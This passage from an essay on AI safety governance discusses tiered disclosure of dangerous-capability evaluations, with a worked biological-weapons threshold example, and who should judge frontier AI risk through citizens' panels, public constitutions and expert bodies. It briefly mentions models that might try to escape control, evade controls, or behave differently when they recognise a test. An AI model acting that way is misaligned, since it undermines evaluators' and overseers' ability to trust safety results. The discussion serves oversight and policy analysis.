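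Cotra (2026) is more sceptical, despite working at METR. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she argues that people cannot develop safety standards if they must rely on an evaluator's opaque judgment. Companies do not yet make standardised claims that an auditor could simply verify, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape control. This is a serious objection to the comparison with financial auditing. An accountant's one-page opinion is informative because readers know roughly what an audit involves and which rules the accountant applied. Without such rules, two careful evaluators could read the same files and reach opposite verdicts, and the public could not tell which to believe.

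Navaie proposes a procedure for deciding what to withhold. A committee with at least one outside expert would record who might misuse the material, how much harm they could do, whether partial release would be enough, and when to reconsider. The members would sign a public log, and anyone could appeal. This would make it harder to use "dangerous information" as a general excuse for withholding material. But the lead researcher would sit on the committee, and when a less consequential claim involves proprietary knowledge, a company's own safety team could replace the outside expert.

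Navaie also allows for delayed release, which works especially well for trade secrets. Competitors may learn a lot from last month's training methods but much less from two-year-old ones. Delay does not make instructions for making a pathogen harmless in the same way.

### A biological-weapons claim in three tiers

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the strength of a claim should depend on how much of its evidence other people can examine. They illustrate this with the claim that an invented model is below a threshold for helping people make weapons. In their example, the developer tested the model on 2,400 prompts and used another AI model to judge the answers.

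In Tier 1, the developer would publish the prompts, code, scoring rules and exact model version so that anyone could rerun the test. The claim would then have full support. Tier 1 is right for tests with harmless prompts, but here it could give dangerous questions and methods to the people the threshold is meant to stop.

Under Tier 2, the prompts stay secret except to a confidential panel of five to seven people, mainly staff of government institutes and academics without ties to the developer. The public gets a summary, the reasons for the redactions and a statement from the panel. In the example, the panel finds the claim adequately supported but gives three caveats. The AI judge disagreed with human judges on about 8 per cent of 200 sampled prompts. The developer did not test the model as an agent, and did not check whether the model behaved differently because it recognised the test.

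The panel was arguably too generous. Suppose the threshold allows dangerous answers to 5 per cent of the prompts, or 120, and the AI judge counts 72, which is 48 below the threshold. If the judge is wrong about 8 per cent of all the answers, it has misjudged 192. The model would be over the threshold if more than 120 of those errors were dangerous answers judged harmless. The panel should have asked which way the errors went before accepting the claim. Still, a reader could make this calculation only because the panel published the error rate, which the developer's own statement had listed as "not estimated".

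In Tier 3, the developer will not show the material even to a confidential panel. It can say that it ran the test and explain why it cannot share the details, but it cannot use the result to claim that the model is below the threshold. The model may be just as safe as it would be under Tier 2, but outsiders cannot tell whether the test was done carefully, so the result should not persuade them.

The proposal's main weakness is that NeurIPS can restrict claims only in papers submitted to it, while developers usually announce that a model is below a threshold in their own reports. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review, but a company can release a model without it. The first panel would also handle at most five papers a year, at 40 to 60 hours of work each. A regulator could apply the same tiers to companies' own reports, and Illinois could ask its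 auditors to do so from 2028.

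## Who should count as a peer in judging frontier AI, 2021–2026

Only six METR employees have free access to Anthropic's offices, and the confidential panels that Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed would have five to seven members each. With so few places, it matters a great deal who gets them. Critics have argued since 2021 that the people who study catastrophic risk are too alike.

### A small field's values

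Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued in *Democratising Risk* that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated research on existential risk. They traced this approach to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's papers of the early 2000s and to three beliefs: that people should explore ways of living beyond human biology (transhumanism), that the best future contains the most total well-being (total utilitarianism), and that the far future can outweigh the present (strong longtermism).

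These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", so it covers both a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress. Most people would probably much prefer the billion years. Cremer and Kemp accepted that an unpopular view may be correct, but thought it risky for the whole field to rely on one, especially when much of the field's money came from a few very rich donors.

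However, someone can reject all three beliefs and still worry about AI, since the deaths of eight billion people would be terrible on almost any moral view. The criticism applies better to the field's recommendations, such as how much danger to accept for the sake of future technology, than to its estimates of how likely disaster is.

In the 2024 version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp recommended studying how extinction might happen separately from the ethics of extinction. They also wanted researchers to state their assumptions openly and use newer methods from climate science and disaster research. Most importantly, they wanted citizens' assemblies to debate the field's policy recommendations, which should then "await the approval of a wider pool of ordinary citizens".

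Two of their reasons concern decisions: the future belongs to everyone, and citizens would block extreme measures that a small group might talk itself into. Their remaining reason concerns evidence. They cited work by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page in support of the claim that a diverse group can be more accurate than a uniform one, even if its members are individually less accurate. A related identity shows how this can happen:

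(error of the average guess)² = average squared error − variance of the guesses

Suppose the true answer is 10. Three similar experts all guess 14, so their average is off by 4. Three very different people guess 3, 8 and 22. Two of these guesses are further off than the experts' guesses, but their overall average is 11, which is off by only 1.

The diverse group does better because its members err in different directions. If they had all read the same alarming or reassuring articles, their errors would not cancel. People can check afterwards whether the errors cancelled in estimates of a weight or a date, but not in estimates of the probability of extinction, so the argument gives only weak support to using a citizens' assembly to estimate that probability.

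### Pluralism and peer review

In 2023, 18 researchers signed a *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, with Gideon Futerman as its principal author. The others included SJ Beard, who had reviewed methods of estimating existential risk, and David Thorstad, a critic of longtermism. The signatories argued that the evidence was too sparse to justify a single approach. They wanted more people to share the power to fund research, and wanted to include people "outside of groups typically considered 'experts'". They admitted that this would take time and money, cause more conflict and make quick agreement harder.

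The statement did not specify how widely the community should extend. On the EA Forum, a critic demanded criteria, arguing that everyone already thinks some kinds of diversity are good and others bad. Futerman conceded that "where the tent stops" is not an easy problem, but trusted a more diverse community to work it out. That answer is rather circular, because somebody has to decide who belongs to the community before it can decide anything.

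The same critic also saw a conflict between radical democracy and respect for peer review. If most voters were climate sceptics and wanted to repeal every climate policy, a radical democrat would have to support the repeal, while a believer in peer review would have to oppose it. Futerman acknowledged the tension and said he had not resolved it.

The conflict is smaller if voters decide on policies and reviewers check facts, much as Collins and Evans proposed. This division is less useful to Cremer and Kemp, who wanted democracy to improve the research as well as the decisions. It also means that a public consultation, however useful, counts as peer review in the post-normal sense only if participants judge evidence rather than just say what they value.

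### The public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to choose between possible answers. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, let members of the public write one. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* how they recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a trial run without this filter had produced poor data.

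Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 (after moderation, 275 statements remained). Software then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and the researchers scored each statement:

consensus score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

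The scoring rule was designed to prevent majority rule, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this process "a kind of rule by the majority". Suppose group A is twice as large as group B, and 95 per cent of A but only 40 per cent of B support a rule. About 77 per cent of all participants support it, yet its score is only 0.38 (0.95 × 0.40). The effective cut-off was 0.723, so a rule with equal support in both groups needed about 85 per cent. The method's drawback is that it drops the most contested questions, on which a developer might most need guidance.

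Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two documents shared about half their ideas, though the public put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people. The models did equally well in tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. But the researchers could not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution.

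The effect on Anthropic's products was small. According to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), the company added one principle, about understanding and accommodating people with disabilities, and kept most of those it had published in May 2023. Anthropic calls its current document, *Claude's Constitution*, "the final authority on our vision for Claude".

The participants stated values, but they never saw a safety test or had to decide whether a result was convincing. They did ask for a chatbot that avoids giving information unless it is highly confident the information is valid, but making that request did not require them to check any evidence about the chatbot itself.

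### Grants, forums and a Belgian panel

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI. One team alternated between public discussion and expert advice to write policies on how a chatbot should handle medical questions, vaccines and wars. Between 75 and 81 per cent of Americans surveyed supported the resulting policies. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in various countries to judge sample answers and compared their preferences with its own rules for model behaviour. It changed some of the rules but kept the right to reject the rest of the suggestions.

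Meta's community forums involved more deliberation. In October 2023 the company and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for online discussions about chatbots. Participants read balanced briefing material, talked in small groups, questioned experts, and answered the same survey before and after. In 2025 the Stanford lab began a similar project on AI agents with several companies.

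Governments have used citizens' panels too. In early 2024 Belgium, which then held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, asked 60 residents chosen by lot to spend three weekends on AI. They met experts and wrote non-binding recommendations for European policy.

The Meta and Belgian participants came closer to judging evidence than the people who wrote the public constitution, because they could question experts and decide whom to believe. But the organisers wanted their opinions on what companies and governments should do, not a verdict on a particular safety claim. A real test would give a panel something like the invented weapons claim and see whether anyone asked which way the AI judge's mistakes went. If well-briefed ordinary people regularly asked such questions, the case for including them would be much stronger.

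### How the expert panels choose their members

The main expert bodies include people from many countries but choose them for their expertise. For the *International AI Safety Report*, governments and international organisations nominate the advisory panel, while Bengio leads a separate team of writers. The first *Singapore Consensus* came out of a 2025 conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including staff of frontier developers.

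The United Nations has the most formal rules. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI with 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general recommends candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may have the same nationality or employer. Citizens of the United States and China, where nearly all frontier developers are based, can therefore hold at most four of the 40 seats.

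This limit keeps two countries from dominating the panel, but it somewhat reduces the panel's direct knowledge of frontier models. None of the three bodies reserves places for people who have lost work to AI or for parents whose children were harmed by a chatbot. Such people might get in if they are also experts, but the sheep farmers of Cumbria would have had as much difficulty joining these bodies as joining the IPCC.

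### Matching people to questions

No panel could have a wide enough range of members to review every kind of AI risk. It is easier to start with one question and look for people who know something about it that specialists may have missed.

| Question | People with useful knowledge | What they can't establish by themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI destroying jobs? | Workers, managers, unions | The effect on the whole economy |
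| Is a chatbot harming its users? | Users, families, teachers, therapists | How common the harm is |
| Is a model safe to release? | Evaluators, developers' staff, people who run hospitals and utilities | How much risk other people should accept |
| Could AI kill everyone? | Researchers in many fields, each with part of the answer | The overall probability |

Developers can collect people's experiences of AI in their jobs and everyday use on a very large scale. In December 2025 an AI interviewer questioned Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. An American technical support specialist reported losing a job because the employer "wanted to replace me with an AI system". An Israeli lawyer who used AI to review contracts feared losing the ability to read without it. Anthropic says in *Societal Impacts* that it uses such research to change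 its products and Claude's behaviour.

These accounts are "extended facts", and an economist with only employment statistics might miss them. But the laid-off specialist knows what the employer intended and doesn't know whether the AI could do the job a year later. All the participants used Claude and had chosen to take part, so the study can't show how many people have lost work. People who avoid AI because they lost their livelihood to it were presumably the least likely to reply.

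Harm to users is similar. A parent can use a transcript, which anyone can read, to show that a chatbot gave a child dangerous advice. The company's records are needed to find out whether this happens in one conversation in a thousand or one in ten million. Like the long COVID patients, families can show researchers that there is something to study.

The most useful outsiders in release decisions may be people with routine jobs. Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in old software, and its developer thinks a month's warning is enough for everyone to install repairs. A hospital's computer manager may know that the scanners run on software nobody has updated for six years and that turning them off means cancelling operations. Like a farmer's knowledge that hill sheep don't thrive behind fences, this comes from doing the job, and no test of the model would reveal it.

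### When everyone has a stake

Funtowicz and Ravetz's definition is hardest to apply to extinction. Only some people have a stake in a dam or a drug trial, but everyone alive has a stake in human survival. All eight billion people therefore count as peers, and the definition can't be used to choose a panel of twelve. Local knowledge doesn't help much either, because nobody has experienced human extinction. Futerman doubted whether it makes sense to call anyone an expert on existential risk.

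That goes a little too far. An alignment researcher may know how models evade controls, and a food supply specialist may know how long cities could last without transport. Each can check part of an argument, as Baum's division of the probability into two parts suggests. Someone still has to choose these people and weigh what they say.

Random selection is the fairest way to choose a panel when everybody has a stake. A panel of 100 drawn from the whole world would have about 18 members from India and only four from the United States. It would represent people's attitudes to risk far better than any existing body. But it would be a poor way to find rare knowledge. If one person in 10,000 could spot a serious flaw in an argument about AI, the chance that a panel of 100 includes at least one of them is:

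1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

The panel would need to hear from specialists, as a jury does, and whoever picked the specialists would have a lot of influence.

Choosing critics deliberately solves the problem of rare knowledge, because an organiser can look for the ablest people on each side and give them the evidence. This doesn't guarantee agreement. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend eight weeks examining each other's arguments. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Still, a government would learn more from knowing precisely why they disagreed than from a panel that agreed at the start.

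Critics also need protection from the people they criticise. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over their paper, partly because of disputes about whether funders would turn against them or their institutions. Nearly two dozen people had reviewed drafts, so the field did not ignore them. But a researcher who depends on one or two donors may well decide that criticism isn't worth the trouble. A developer that chooses its own critics creates the same problem, so a public body should choose and pay them instead.

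Representation by interest works well for jobs, where a union and an employers' association can each send someone, but badly for estimating the probability of extinction. Patients, shareholders and farmers all want to survive, and belonging to one of these groups gives nobody special knowledge of the odds. They may still disagree about what to do, as patients and parents might over a cap on AI, and people in a country with no AI industry may see mostly danger. People not yet born have perhaps the largest interest, but any organisation that claims to speak for them has to guess what they would want.

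Of the three groups, chosen critics are therefore the best for checking the evidence about extinction, and randomly selected people are the best for deciding how much of the risk to accept. Interest groups should be able to question both panels, but giving them votes would favour whichever was best organised. Unlike with a dam or a drug trial, this arrangement could still exclude many of the people at risk. If Americans chosen by lot accepted a one in a thousand risk of extinction, they would also be accepting it for Nigerians and Indonesians, who had no chance of being picked.
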